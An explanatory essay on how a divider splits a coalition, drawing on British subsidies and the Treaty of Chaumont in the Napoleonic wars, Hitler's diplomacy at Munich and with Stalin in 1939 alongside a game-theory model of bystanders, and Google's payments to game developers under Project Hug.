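Prussia went to war with France in October 1806. Napoleon destroyed its main armies within weeks, before the Russians could arrive, and Prussia lost more than half its territory in the peace of 1807. Prussia's quarrel with Britain over Hanover also delayed help. According to Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates, the House of Commons did not approve £80,000 for Prussia until March 1807, after Britain and Prussia had made peace. Hanover kept Prussia neutral only briefly, but it helped leave Prussia with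 few allies when the war began.

### Britain's counter-bids

Britain answered France's side payments by paying its own allies. The British spymaster William Wickham said of the allies that "without money, they cannot possibly go on, and without them we can do nothing". Nester (2023), in *Of Blood and Treasure*, quotes this as the best summary of the policy. Nester's publisher, Pen & Sword, puts the total at £65,830,228, paid to about thirty allies between 1793 and 1815. That was only about 4% of what the wars cost Britain.

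According to *Guineas and Gunpowder* (2014), a review of Sherwig's history of British subsidies, the largest recipients included Portugal and Spain, which received more than £19 million between 1808 and 1815. Between 1812 and 1815, Russia, Prussia and Austria together received almost £15 million, and smaller states more than £6 million. The foreign secretary, Lord Castlereagh, estimated that a British soldier on the continent cost £60 to £70 a year, whereas Britain offered its allies £10 to £15 for each of their soldiers.

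France could offer coalition members territory and peace, while Britain offered cash and weapons to those that kept fighting. Britain often paid in monthly instalments, so a member that made peace would lose the remaining payments. This should have discouraged members from leaving, but Britain's record of keeping them in the war before 1807 was dismal. Henry Bankes, a member of parliament, reviewed that record when the House of Commons discussed the £80,000 for Prussia.

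| Recipient | British aid | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Sardinia | £200,000 a year from 1793 | Separate peace in less than three years |
| Prussia | £300,000 in advance and £50,000 a month | Separate peace in 1795 |
| Austria | Loans of about £6.2 million in 1796–97 | Separate peace in 1797 |
| Russia | £300,000 in advance and £50,000 a month from 1798 | Became an enemy |
| Austria | Loan of £2 million in 1800 | Defeat at Marengo |

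(The printed speech has "Russia" where the table has Prussia in the second row, but Prussia was the power that made peace in 1795.)

Most of these members left because France had beaten them, and a monthly payment is worth little to a government whose capital is about to fall. Prussia is the clearest exception, because it left to use its army in Poland instead. Lord Howick, who had succeeded Fox, agreed with Bankes that many of the subsidies had been unwise. He opposed paying foreign powers to join a war in which they had no aims of their own, but thought Britain should remain free to help those already fighting, or ready to fight, for common interests.

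The payments also caused quarrels. When Britain subsidised Prussia in 1794, other potential allies resented being left out, and from 1805 Britain offered support to anyone who would fight Napoleon. Russia's rate that year was £1.25 million for every 100,000 soldiers, according to Andrew Roberts's biography of Napoleon, as cited in Isegoria's *Payments to allies amounted to 14 per cent of British government revenue* (2025). Napoleon tried to exploit the resentment in May 1805 by ordering caricatures of an Englishman, purse in hand, asking different powers to take his money.

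Britain sometimes gave territory too. In 1813 it gave Sweden £1 million, support for its claim to Norway, and Guadeloupe, a Caribbean island captured from France. According to Hansard, Castlereagh later told the Commons that it had been extremely desirable to give Sweden a French possession to secure its co-operation. The peace of 1814 returned Guadeloupe to France. As with Hanover, one government had promised the same territory to two others, but Britain paid Sweden £1 million for the loss, according to Hansard's *The Budget*. An opposition member complained, correctly, that the whole transaction had lost money, but Sweden had already fought in the campaign and had no reason to change sides over the island.

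### Napoleon's offers in 1813 and 1814

Napoleon lost most of his army in Russia in 1812. Prussia, which had sent troops with him, changed sides in March 1813. Austria was still formally his ally, and its emperor, Francis, was his father-in-law. If Austria had stayed neutral, France might well have held off Russia and Prussia, so Austria was probably the pivotal member.

That spring Napoleon offered Austria Silesia, a rich Prussian province, if it would fight on his side. The Austrian foreign minister, Metternich, preferred to mediate. In May Napoleon tried to bypass him by sending an envoy to Alexander, who would not negotiate without Austria. Metternich then proposed terms that would have left France very powerful but taken away its Polish satellite and part of its position in Germany. Napoleon let the talks end without an agreement, and Austria declared war in August.

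In a November speech to the Commons, printed in Hansard, Castlereagh said that Austria could have joined the war only because it had itself become convinced that France would accept no fair settlement. Britain's aid to Austria was fairly modest, at £1 million in bills of credit, 100,000 firearms and other supplies. Castlereagh was defending the government's policy and had reason to make the allies look patient, but his explanation fits the order of events, because Austria negotiated first and fought only when the talks failed.

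In October 1813, during the battle of Leipzig, Napoleon released a captured Austrian general with a peace proposal for Francis, but got no answer. After winning the battle, the allies made a generous offer of their own. The Frankfurt proposals of November would have set France's frontiers at the Rhine, the Alps and the Pyrenees, which would have let it keep Belgium.

This offer was perhaps Napoleon's best chance to divide the coalition. Britain had fought for twenty years partly to keep France out of Belgium, while Metternich wanted a strong France to balance Russia. A quick acceptance might have forced them to choose between making peace and keeping their alliance together. Napoleon replied evasively, and by the time he accepted the terms in December, the allies had advanced and wanted France back within its old frontiers. The allies also tried to separate Napoleon from his subjects by publishing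 a declaration that they were fighting his dominance rather than France.

The allies repeated their harsher demand at Châtillon in February 1814. Napoleon had given his negotiator wide powers after a defeat, but withdrew them when he quickly won several battles. On 21 February he wrote to Francis of Austria asking for peace on the Frankfurt terms. The attempt had some chance because the allies were quarrelling and some of their commanders wanted an armistice. But Napoleon had just raised his demands after a few victories, which gave Austria little reason to think he would keep to a settlement once he had recovered.

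### The Treaty of Chaumont

Britain, Austria, Russia and Prussia answered with the Treaty of Chaumont, dated 1 March 1814 and signed about a week later. Each power signed the same terms with each of the others, and Hansard prints those terms in full.

| Subject | What the powers promised |
|---|---|
| Soldiers | 150,000 each in the field, not counting garrisons |
| Peace | No separate negotiation, truce or peace with France |
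| Money | £5 million from Britain for 1814, in equal shares for the other three |
| Later French attacks | 60,000 soldiers from each ally to the power attacked |
| Duration | Twenty years, with talks on renewal three years before the end |

Britain's money came to about £11 a year for each soldier that Austria, Prussia and Russia had to supply. Britain would pay in monthly instalments until the month of the final peace, then give Austria and Prussia two more months' money and Russia four, because Russia's troops had the furthest to march home. A power that left early would forfeit the remaining instalments and this last payment.

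Each power could also station officers with the others' armies to report home on military operations, so it could check whether its allies were really fighting.

A member that expected its allies to go home after the peace might try to win France's favour before they left. At Chaumont the allies therefore promised to come to one another's aid after the war, within two months of a request. Because Britain had a small army, it could send hired foreign troops or pay £20 a year for each missing infantryman and £30 for each cavalryman. Paying instead of sending any troops would have cost it £1.3 million a year.

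No court could enforce the treaty. An ally that broke it would have lost British money and the promise of protection, but a large enough French offer could in principle have made up for both.

### Why the last coalition held

British money probably explains the size of the 1814 coalition better than its unity, since Britain had also paid earlier coalitions that broke up sooner. Roberts calculates that payments to allies took 14% of British government revenue in both 1794 and 1814. Prussia left soon after the 1794 payments, but none of the major allies left in 1814. The same share of revenue bought far more by then because Britain had grown much richer, and Castlereagh reported sending 900,000 muskets abroad in 1813 alone.

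The Treaty of Chaumont cannot be the main reason the coalition held together either, because it came so late. The coalition had already survived the Frankfurt proposals and the defeats of February, and Paris fell about three weeks after the signing. An earlier ban on separate peace had also failed to hold Austria. Britain and Russia agreed in 1805 to make peace only by common consent, and Austria joined them that August but made its own peace in December, after Austerlitz. Chaumont's protection against later attacks might have mattered more in a longer war.

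Napoleon's lost credibility mattered more. In the same debate in November 1813, George Canning, a former foreign secretary, told the Commons that Napoleon's vassals could never trust him again, even if Austria gave him another daughter and another 30,000 soldiers. Canning was arguing for more war funding, so his certainty should be treated with some caution. Napoleon's reputation was bad long before 1813, yet after the Hanover affair Austria still gave him an archduchess to marry in 1810, and both Austria and Prussia sent troops to Russia with him in 1812. They did not need to trust him while they feared what he would do if they refused.

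The disaster in Russia reduced his allies' fear of Napoleon, which is the best explanation of why so many of them turned against him in 1813. But his military weakness alone does not explain why they stayed together. A weaker France was a less dangerous partner, so Austria had good reasons to want a deal, and Metternich spent much of 1813 looking for terms. Napoleon refused to accept limits, which left Austria little alternative to resisting him now that he was weak enough to resist.

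The historian Paul Schroeder made a broader version of this argument in *The Transformation of European Politics* (1994). He held that the earlier coalitions failed partly because their members, like France, wanted territory and security at their neighbours' expense, so each could be tempted by a separate deal. They eventually learned that no such deal with Napoleon would last, because he treated every settlement as a starting point for further demands. In Schroeder's view, by 1813 and 1814 their leaders had begun to seek security in a settlement that all the great powers could accept, rather than in individual gains.

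This explains why the allies planned to co-operate for twenty years when they were close to winning, which military weakness does not explain. Nester credits the system they built with preventing a serious conflict among the great powers for two generations. It is harder to show that the allied leaders had changed their minds before Napoleon lost his army, since they had known about his broken promises for years. The allies also kept competing for territory. In January 1815 Austria and Britain signed a secret defensive alliance with France because they feared that Prussia and Russia would fight to keep Saxony and Poland.

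The dispute ended in a compromise. When Napoleon returned from exile that March, he found a copy of the secret treaty in Paris and sent it to Alexander, hoping to turn him against Austria and Britain. The four powers had by then renewed their alliance, and Britain voted another £5 million for the other three. Alexander is said to have shown the copy to Metternich and thrown it into the fire.

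## Germany divides its opponents, 1938 to 1939

Napoleon's opponents had learned by 1814 to distrust any separate deal with him. Adolf Hitler, Germany's dictator, had a similar reputation by September 1938, but Britain and France still made another agreement with him at Munich. *What's the context* (2013), an account by the British government's historians, describes the Munich crisis as the latest episode in a five-year standoff in which Hitler had repeatedly made and broken promises.

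Hitler divided his opponents in two ways. In 1938 he claimed that he was threatening Czechoslovakia over a single grievance and would want nothing more once it was settled, which gave other countries less reason to fear that they would be next. By the summer of 1939 few governments believed this, so he instead offered the Soviet Union more than Britain and France did. It was the one power that could have helped them defend Poland.

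### The last territorial claim

Hitler wanted the Sudetenland, a part of Czechoslovakia where about three million people lived, most of them ethnic Germans. He based his demand on self-determination, the principle that a people may choose its own state. France had promised by treaty to defend Czechoslovakia, and the Soviet Union had promised to help if France did.

In a speech on 26 September 1938, Hitler promised that Germany would have "no more territorial problems" in Europe once the Sudeten question was settled, and added, "We don't want any Czechs!" (*German Assurance to Czechoslovakia of 26th September 1938*, a Nuremberg prosecution document). But in May he had told his generals that he intended to smash Czechoslovakia by military action, according to History Today's *The Munich Conference*.

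On 30 September 1938 Britain, France, Italy and Germany agreed that Germany would take the Sudetenland from Czechoslovakia. Neither Czechoslovakia nor the Soviet Union took part in the talks. Poland annexed Trans-Olza, a small border district, two days later, and in November German and Italian arbitrators gave Hungary part of southern Slovakia. Poland and Hungary could have helped to defend Czechoslovakia, but they gained land from its defeat.

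In January 1934 Germany and Poland had also promised not to use force against each other for ten years. The British government's War Blue Book, reproduced on ibiblio, includes several speeches in which Hitler praised this agreement. In the Berlin speech about the Sudetenland, eleven months before he invaded Poland, he said that it would bring "lasting pacification".

In March 1939, after Hitler had broken the Munich Agreement, the British prime minister, Neville Chamberlain, said that Germany's moves into the Rhineland, Austria and the Sudetenland had all shocked the world, but that there had been something to be said for each. Lord Halifax, his foreign secretary, admitted that Hitler had broken earlier assurances, but said that until after Munich, Hitler's actions had arguably fitted a principle of bringing Germans into Germany and leaving non-Germans out.

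Both men were defending their own policy, and Halifax insisted that they had hoped Hitler would stop but had not relied on it. Still, they described the pattern accurately, because the places Hitler had moved into by then were mostly German-speaking.

The French prime minister, Édouard Daladier, warned British ministers in April 1938 that Hitler wanted to dominate the continent, but he was unwilling to fight without Britain. Duff Cooper, who resigned from the British government over Munich, had urged his colleagues not to see the problem only in terms of Czechoslovakia. In his resignation speech, he said that Britain should have fought to stop one power from dominating Europe by force (Speakola). Winston Churchill told the Commons on 5 October 1938 that peace depended on deterring the aggressor while trying to redress grievances (International Churchill Society).

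### Why a bystander might stay out

In the earlier models, coalition members knew what the divider wanted, and the coalition failed because of payments or because members doubted one another. *First They Came for the Others* (Che, Huang and Lim, 2026) explains how a coalition can fail when its members are unsure what the attacker wants. The title comes from Martin Niemöller's lines about people who stayed silent while the Nazis came for one group after another.

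In the model, an attacker has two possible victims. It would gain b₁ from conquering the first and b₂ from conquering the second. Both values lie between 0 and 1, and only the attacker knows them, but everyone knows that b₁ is at least as large as b₂. Everyone also knows the cost of each attack, c, which can include diplomatic and moral costs.

A conquered state loses ℓ, and a state that fights pays d whatever the result. The attacker wins with probability p₁ against one state fighting alone and with a lower probability, p₂, against both together. In the worked example, p₁ is 0.8, p₂ is 0.2 and d is 0.4 times ℓ. If conquest costs a state 100, its expected losses are:

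| Choice | Formula | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| Surrender | ℓ | 100 |
| Fight alone | p₁ℓ + d | 120 |
| Fight together | p₂ℓ + d | 60 |

The attacker moves first. If it attacks the first state, that state surrenders or fights. If the first state fights, the second state sees this and decides whether to join. If the attacker hasn't had to fight both states together, it can then attack the second.

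If everyone knew that b₂ was greater than c, the second state would know it would be attacked next. It would lose 100 by staying out and 60 by joining, so it would join. The first state would expect this help and fight. The attacker would therefore attack only if a war against both was worth the losses, which requires p₂(b₁ + b₂) to be at least 2c. It could never take the two one at a time, because they would unite whenever both were in danger.

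Now suppose that the second state doesn't know b₂ and thinks it has a probability φ of being next. Staying out then costs it φℓ on average, while joining still costs p₂ℓ + d. It stays out if φ is no higher than its threshold:

κ = (p₂ℓ + d)/ℓ

Here κ is 0.2 + 0.4 = 0.6, so the second state will help only if it thinks it is more than 60% likely to be next. If it won't help, the first state surrenders, because fighting alone is worse than surrender.

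### Why a costly attack can look like an exception

The second state can learn something from the attack itself. In the simplest case, the attacker's two benefits are independent random draws, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and b₁ is the larger. An attacker that expects surrender attacks the first state if b₁ is at least c, which has probability 1 − c². Both benefits are at least c with probability (1 − c)². After seeing an attack, the second state therefore puts its chance of being next at:

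φ(c) = (1 − c)²/(1 − c²) = (1 − c)/(1 + c)

These formulas give the following results at several costs. The last column assumes that the two states fail to unite whenever failure is possible.

| Cost of attack, c | Second state's chance of being next, φ | Second state's response | Probability of an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.82 | Joins | 0.50 |
| 0.15 | 0.74 | Joins | 0.125 |
| 0.20 | 0.67 | Joins | 0 |
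| 0.25 | 0.60 | Stays out | 0.9375 |
| 0.50 | 0.33 | Stays out | 0.75 |

At first, a higher cost deters attacks. No attacks occur when the cost is between 0.20 and 0.25, because no attacker would gain enough to justify fighting both states. But when the cost reaches 0.25, φ falls to 0.6 and the second state becomes willing to stay out. The first state then surrenders, so every attacker with b₁ of at least 0.25 attacks. The probability of an attack jumps from zero to 1 − 0.25² = 0.9375, and the probability that the second state is also attacked jumps from zero to 0.5625.

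If an attacker expects heavy losses, its attack on one of two states looks more like a response to something special about that state. The attacker needs a large benefit to justify each attack, and it is less likely to have two such benefits than one. When expected losses are small, almost any attacker willing to attack one of the states would also attack the other.

If conquest is widely considered unthinkable, fewer governments will attempt it, but one that does will seem to have an exceptional reason. Che and colleagues suggest this reading of Germany's move into the Rhineland in 1936 and Russia's annexation of Crimea in 2014. The effect depends on how the attacker's benefits vary between victims. If it valued two victims equally, an attack on one would always start a campaign, however much the attacker stood to lose.

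### Linked fates, propaganda and treaties

The more closely an attacker's benefits from attacking two states are correlated, the more one state can learn about its own danger from an attack on the other. Mátyás Rákosi, Hungary's communist leader, described removing his opponents slice by slice, by "salami tactics". Each group could see the attack on another as a separate quarrel. Opponents are also easier to divide when the attacker has a publicly known reason to want the first victim, such as an old border claim.

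Propaganda can influence the same judgement. An attacker wants its grievance to seem unique, while its first victim wants others to see a larger plan. Che and colleagues treat such messages as truthful signals of whether the attacker values the first victim much more than the second. This assumption fits Munich badly because Hitler's assurances were false. A ruler with wider plans had as much reason to give them as a ruler with one grievance, so the assurances alone should have persuaded nobody. Hitler's record of taking German-speaking areas probably did more to make them believable.

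Wishful thinking may have helped Germany too. Che and colleagues describe a bystander that finds it painful to believe it is in danger. In their worked example, the bystander gives this feeling as much weight as the real risk and can convince itself that the risk is half what the evidence suggests, which raises its threshold for helping from 0.6 to 0.8. They also describe "magical thinking", in which a state imagines that its neutrality will make the attacker spare it. The Netherlands and Belgium hoped that neutrality would keep them out of the war, but Germany invaded both in May 1940.

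Treaties can make division easier or harder. When c is 0.20, the states would unite and nobody would attack. Suppose that ℓ is 1 and the attacker signs a non-aggression treaty with the second state, and that either would lose 0.05 by breaking it. The attacker would then turn on the second state next only if b₂ were at least 0.25, so the second state's estimated chance of being next falls from 0.67 to 0.59. Helping the first state would break the treaty, so the second state's threshold for helping rises to 0.65. Its chance of being next is below that threshold, so it stays out.

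In this case, the treaty raises the probability of an attack on the first state from zero to 0.96. It also gives the second state, which signed it for protection, a 0.56 probability of being attacked later. The German-Polish agreement of 1934 may have had a similar effect in 1938, though Poland's dislike of Czechoslovakia and the land it gained could also explain its choice.

A mutual-defence treaty has the opposite effect because it penalises a state that refuses to help. When c is 0.50, the second state thinks it has only a one-in-three chance of being next, but a penalty slightly above 0.27 is enough to make it join. An alliance can also discourage help to outsiders, because a state that expects its allies to defend it later has less reason to fight for a non-member now.

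### What the model leaves out

The jump at a cost of 0.25 depends partly on which outcome the states expect. Above that cost, they could still unite if the first state expected help and the second saw any attack as a sign of wider ambitions. The model therefore shows when division is possible but doesn't predict that it will happen. Che and colleagues also study a case in which the states unite only some of the time. The jump remains, but above 0.25 there are fewer attacks than when division is certain.

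Munich also does not prove that Britain misjudged Hitler. In March 1939 Chamberlain said that nothing Britain, France or the Soviet Union could have done would have saved Czechoslovakia from invasion. His argument concerns p₂, not Hitler's intentions. If the attacker had an even chance of beating both states, κ would rise from 0.6 to 0.9, and Britain could sensibly have stayed out even if it thought a later attack very likely. Chamberlain also said that Britain had sped up rearmament after Munich. Che and colleagues acknowledge Ripsman and Levy's argument that appeasement was largely a way to buy time.

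The model also assumes that the bystander gains nothing from the attack, but Poland and Hungary took land in 1938, so models of side payments explain their behaviour better. It further assumes that conquering the first state doesn't make the attacker stronger against the second, whereas Germany gained Czech territory and arms factories. By April 1939 the Soviet ambassador had to ask Berlin whether the Czech Skoda Works would fulfil its contracts to supply his country with war material.

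### Prague changes the inference

On 15 March 1939 German troops occupied the rest of the Czech lands, putting about eight million Czechs under German rule. Hungary seized Ruthenia, in the east of Czechoslovakia, the same week. In a speech in Birmingham on 17 March, Chamberlain asked whether this was "the last attack upon a small State" or whether others would follow, but he made no effort to answer, as Self notes in *Coming War, March–September 1939*.

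Halifax came closer to an answer on 20 March, when he said that states which thought a direct attack unlikely had avoided promising to defend one another, for fear of getting drawn into other people's wars. He said they became more willing to make such promises once they saw "no apparent guarantee against successive attacks". This is very close to the reasoning in the model. Hitler had broken the pattern that made his earlier moves look limited, so Britain had to assume that more states might be next.

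On 31 March Chamberlain told the Commons that Britain would support Poland if Germany threatened its independence and Poland chose to resist. In the same statement, reproduced in ibiblio's *The British War Blue Book*, he admitted that the government had no official confirmation of rumours that Germany planned an attack. France gave Poland the same assurance.

The guarantee made it harder for Britain to stay out of a war over Poland, as a mutual-defence treaty would. But it also weakened Britain's position with the Soviet Union, because Joseph Stalin, the Soviet leader, no longer had to promise anything in return for Britain and France defending Poland. They still badly needed his help, and *Fiasco* (2020) concludes that they could do little for the Poles without it. The Soviet Union was now pivotal to any coalition against Germany, so Germany and its opponents both had reason to offer it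 a deal.

### The talks in Moscow

On 17 April Maxim Litvinov, the Soviet foreign minister, proposed an alliance in which Britain, France and the Soviet Union would all make binding promises. Three weeks later Britain replied by asking for a one-sided Soviet declaration of support. Chamberlain had little enthusiasm for the alliance. In March he had written to his sister of his "most profound mistrust of Russia" and his doubts about the Red Army's ability to attack. *1939*, an article from Russia's state-run Presidential Library, quotes the letter and is sceptical of Western motives.

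Vyacheslav Molotov replaced Litvinov in May, and the talks continued. One dispute was over the Baltic states. Stalin feared Germany might attack through them, but Britain didn't want to guarantee countries that hadn't asked, and worried that the Soviet Union might use a guarantee as an excuse to intervene. By late July the three governments had agreed on much of the political text and on starting military talks.

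The British and French officers travelled on a slow merchant ship and reached Leningrad only on 9 August. Admiral Drax, who led the British group, had no written authority to negotiate. Kliment Voroshilov, the Soviet defence commissar, asked whether the Red Army could cross Poland and Romania to fight Germany. The Soviet Union had no border with Germany, so without permission to cross, its army would have to wait for the Germans to reach it.

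The British and French delegates replied that Poland and Romania would surely let the Red Army in once Germany attacked, and suggested that the Soviet government ask them directly. Voroshilov said it was up to Britain and France to persuade their own allies. But Poland had fought a war with Soviet Russia less than twenty years before, and its government refused. The talks adjourned on 21 August without an answer.

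The British and French delegates' slow journey and lack of authority may have made Stalin doubt that they were serious, but securing passage for Soviet troops through Poland was the harder problem. Crawford lists a divider's own allies among its main obstacles, and Britain and France, who were trying to build a coalition, were also obstructed by an ally. Only Poland could grant passage, and it had reason to fear that the Soviet troops would stay, so British pressure might not have been enough.

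### The German offer

On 26 July 1939 Karl Schnurre, a German economic official, took Georgy Astakhov, the senior Soviet diplomat in Berlin, to dinner. According to Schnurre's account, one of the German documents in ibiblio's *Analytical List of Documents*, Astakhov said that his country felt seriously threatened, partly because Munich seemed to have given Germany a free hand in eastern Europe. The Munich agreement had secured British and French acquiescence in 1938, and it was now helping Germany again by giving the Soviet Union a reason to doubt both countries.

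Schnurre then said that Britain could at best offer Moscow a part in a European war and the hostility of Germany, while Germany could offer neutrality and, if Moscow wanted it, an understanding about German and Soviet interests. Astakhov asked that evening about German aims in the Baltic states, Romania and the Ukrainian-speaking lands that had once belonged to Austria, which helped show what such an understanding would need to cover.

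On 2 August the German foreign minister, Joachim von Ribbentrop, pretended to Astakhov that Germany was in no hurry. Twelve days later he asked for an early meeting and offered to go to Moscow himself. He wrote that there was "no question between the Baltic and the Black Seas" that the two countries couldn't settle. Molotov asked whether Germany would sign a non-aggression pact, help improve Soviet relations with Japan and join in guaranteeing the Baltic states, and Germany agreed to all three.

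By 18 August Ribbentrop was warning that war with Poland might begin any day. On 20 August Hitler wrote to Stalin, accepting a Soviet draft of the pact and asking him to receive Ribbentrop within three days. This haste weakened Germany's bargaining position, but it probably made the offer more believable, since Hitler clearly needed Soviet neutrality at once.

ibiblio's *Analytical List of Documents* shows how quickly the final bargaining went. On the evening of 23 August, the Soviet side demanded the Latvian ports of Libau and Windau. Ribbentrop cabled Berlin at 8:05 p.m., and Hitler's agreement had reached Moscow by 11 p.m. Under the ten-year pact, each country promised not to attack the other or join any group of powers aimed at it.

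A secret protocol put Finland, Estonia and Latvia in the Soviet sphere of influence and Lithuania in the German one. It divided Poland along the rivers Narew, Vistula and San, and left open whether a Polish state would survive. Germany also declared that it had no political interest in south-eastern Europe, where the Soviet Union wanted Bessarabia, a province of Romania.

| What the Soviet Union might want | Britain and France | Germany |
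|---|---|---|
| To stay out of war | A promise to fight if Germany attacked | Neutrality |
| Land | None | Half of Poland, Finland, Estonia, Latvia and a free hand in Bessarabia |
| Access to Poland | Only if Poland agreed | Part of the division of territory |
| Help with Japan | No comparable offer | An offer to use German influence |
| Protection from Germany | Military help | Germany's own promise |

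Britain and France could make a better offer than Hitler only on protection from Germany. Hitler had the advantage on everything else. He could give away other countries' land because he was about to attack one of them and had no duty to protect the rest. Britain and France were trying to build a coalition to defend small states, so they could hardly win members by handing those states over.

Germany also had to consider its ally Japan, a rival of the Soviet Union. Hitler dealt with Japan's likely objections to the planned German-Soviet pact by telling it too late for them to have any effect. The Japanese ambassador, Hiroshi Oshima, learned about the pact by telephone late on 21 August. He warned that the Soviet Union, freed from worry in Europe, would strengthen its position in East Asia. A German official replied that Berlin had waited half a year for Japan to respond to German approaches.

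### What the governments knew about one another

Germany knew little about the talks in Moscow. In May its ambassador there, Count Schulenburg, wrote that it was extraordinarily difficult to learn anything about them. He also feared that the Soviet government would show any German offer to Britain and France to get better terms from them. At the end of June Hitler ordered his diplomats to stop approaching the Soviet government. In July Ernst von Weizsäcker, the senior official at the German Foreign Office, still couldn't imagine that the Soviet Union would let the Moscow talks fail.

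The Soviet government had the reverse fear. Schulenburg reported in June that it suspected Germany of using trade talks only to block a Soviet agreement with Britain, and of planning to drop them afterwards. But it also had better information. In late June its representative in Rome reported a German plan that Italy's foreign minister had described to him. The plan included a non-aggression pact, a joint guarantee of the Baltic states and help with Japan, and Molotov asked about each of these in August. On the night of the signing, Stalin also identified a confidential British approach to Hitler as a letter from Chamberlain that had arrived only that day.

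Britain received reports that the Soviet Union might turn to Germany but treated them as a bargaining tactic. It also had a public warning on 22 July, when the Soviet press announced that trade talks with Germany had resumed. The announcement may have been meant partly to put pressure on London, so British officials had reason to suspect a bluff. But they wrongly assumed that if the Soviet Union was using the talks as leverage, it could not also be seriously considering a deal with Germany.

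### Was Stalin ever available to the West?

Angelo Tasca, an Italian former communist who wrote as A. Rossi, argues in *The Russo-German Alliance* (1949) that Britain and France could offer Stalin only a fight against Hitler, with all its risks, and that Stalin lost interest in collective security once he saw a chance to profit from an agreement with Hitler. As evidence, Rossi cites the Soviet ambassador's statement to Weizsäcker on 17 April 1939 that ideological differences need not prevent better relations. Molotov's toast on the night of the pact gives this view some support, because he credited a speech Stalin had made in March with bringing about the change in relations.

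Other historians, including Geoffrey Roberts, think the Soviet government really preferred the alliance with Britain and France for most of the summer. Litvinov proposed it on the same day the ambassador saw Weizsäcker. By Weizsäcker's own account, he raised the subject of Soviet talks with the West before the ambassador turned to politics. On this view, Western delay and the dispute over passage eventually convinced Stalin that he would have to fight Germany largely alone.

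The British government had good reason to prefer Rossi's account. *Fiasco* recounts that after the war began, the government prepared a White Paper blaming the Soviet side for the failure of the talks, but never published it. Molotov's toast is also weak evidence, because he was flattering Stalin in front of his new partners.

After the July dinner, Schnurre privately thought that Moscow hadn't decided what to do and was delaying with both sides. His judgement may be the most useful evidence, and it fits Stalin's behaviour better than either a fixed plan to join Hitler or a firm commitment to the West. Stalin was probably still open to an agreement with Britain and France into August, but his terms included access to Poland. Even if Britain and France had sent senior ministers sooner, they might still have failed to secure that access.

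### June 1941

Germany invaded Poland on 1 September 1939, and Britain and France declared war two days later. The pact failed to keep them out, but it spared Germany a major war in the east while German forces defeated France in 1940. The Soviet Union invaded eastern Poland on 17 September and annexed the Baltic states and Bessarabia the next summer. Finland, also in the Soviet sphere, fought back and lost territory but kept its independence.

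Che and colleagues compare the pact to a non-aggression treaty that reassures a bystander, because it made the attack on Poland look less like the start of an attack on the Soviet Union. Reassurance explains part of the pact's appeal to Stalin, but he also received land. Even if he distrusted Hitler completely, he could still have wanted the territory and the time to prepare. The bargain was believable in 1939 because Germany needed it, but Hitler had much less reason to keep it once France had fallen.

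In August 1939 Stalin gave Ribbentrop his word of honour at the Kremlin that the Soviet Union would not betray its partner. In the spring of 1941 Stalin dismissed repeated warnings of a German attack as disinformation or provocation. Germany invaded on 22 June, twenty-two months into a ten-year pact. Three weeks later Britain and the Soviet Union agreed to fight together and to make no separate peace.

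## Google's payments to game developers

From 2019, Google offered large game developers separate deals, the biggest worth about $360 million. Its calculations about these developers are known because Epic Games, the maker of Fortnite, sued and brought Google's internal papers into court. In 2023 a jury found the deals unlawful.

Google develops Android, the operating system on all smartphones sold outside China except Apple's. Most Android users get their apps from Google's Play Store, which took 30% of most in-app purchases. Android users could also install other app stores, which Apple did not allow on iPhones. Users prefer the store with the most apps, and developers prefer the store with the most users, so a rival store has to attract many of both. Large game developers could have supplied such a store with games. In this case, Google was the divider and the developers were possible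 members of a coalition against it, although they never formed a formal alliance.

### Fortnite stays outside the store

In 2018 Epic released Fortnite for Android through its own website and Samsung's Galaxy Store. Google feared that the launch would "legitimize" another store and cause "contagion" among developers, according to the appeal ruling, *Epic Games, Inc. v. Google LLC* (McKeown, 2025). It offered Epic a special package worth $147 million to bring the game to the Play Store, and Epic refused. Google vice president Purnima Kochikar testified that Fortnite was then earning about $1 million a day on Apple devices. If it had earned as much through the Play Store, Google's 30% commission would have been about $110 million a year.

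Epic struggled to distribute Fortnite on its own. Android users had to complete more than 15 steps to download the game directly, and Google warned them that the software might harm their phones. Epic found that 35% of those who started gave up after seeing the warnings. In April 2020 it brought the game to the Play Store, and that August it secretly added its own payment system to avoid Google's fee. Google removed the game within hours, and Epic sued the same day.

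### Pricing each developer

Google responded to the risk of contagion with Project Hug, which it later renamed the Games Velocity Program. Hollister, who covered the trial for The Verge, lists the 22 developers that Google targeted in 2019, including Nintendo, Electronic Arts, Activision and Riot Games. About 20 signed. Epic says in its complaint, which WRAL TechWire quotes, that Google identified the developers "most at risk" of leaving and approached each with an offer.

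The clearest example of the method is Google's deal with Activision Blizzard, the maker of Call of Duty and Candy Crush. The trial judge, James Donato, summarised the evidence in an order that Google (2025) reprinted in an appendix to its Supreme Court petition. By Google's estimates, users spent more on Activision's games than on those of any other developer in the programme. Activision had complained loudly about the 30% fee, and Google had heard that Activision might open its own store. Google estimated that it could lose $243 million a year if Activision withdrew its games, and its staff discussed the risk that other developers would follow. Google offered Activision about $360 million over three years, and Activision signed in January 2020.

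That is $120 million a year, or about half of what Google thought it could lose. If Google had paid entirely in cash and the deal was certain to keep Activision's games in the store, it would have broken even if the chance of losing them otherwise was about one in two. The risk that other developers would follow Activision made the deal worthwhile even if that chance was lower.

Google also used "value exchange models" to compare what developers paid with what they got in return. For the 100 developers with the worst balance, it estimated that the Play Store's services were worth 19% of revenue on average, while the fee was 30%. Together, these developers were overpaying by an estimated $1.43 billion a year. From these figures, Google could tell which developers had the most to gain from an alternative.

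Cutting the fee to 19% for those developers would have cost Google the whole $1.43 billion every year. Google's Play business team at one point asked for $575 million to fund Project Hug through 2022. That was well under half the annual cost of the fee cut and covered several years of deals, although the final cost was probably higher. Kochikar wrote in an email quoted by Hollister that the models supported the idea that custom deals would satisfy developers. She seemed to favour a "policy change without a public change to the business model". This was selective accommodation, since Google made concessions to the developers it most feared losing while the rest kept paying the full fee.

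Google didn't need AI for any of this. It had the sales data because most developers had to use its billing system, and its staff dealt regularly with the largest developers. It could use ordinary financial analysis to estimate what each developer's departure would cost. It was much harder to tell whether a developer really intended to leave.

### What Google paid and what it asked for

Developers received much of the money as advertising credits and joint marketing. Kochikar said that under the credits Google "would spend one dollar for every three dollars they spend" (*Google just got a chance to explain*, 2023). The credits probably cost Google less than their face value, and they gave developers a reason to buy more of its advertising.

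They also make the deals hard to value. In one document, Google valued its 2020 offer to Riot Games, the maker of League of Legends, at more than $90 million in "total enterprise value", Hollister reports. Epic said in its complaint that Google paid Riot about $30 million.

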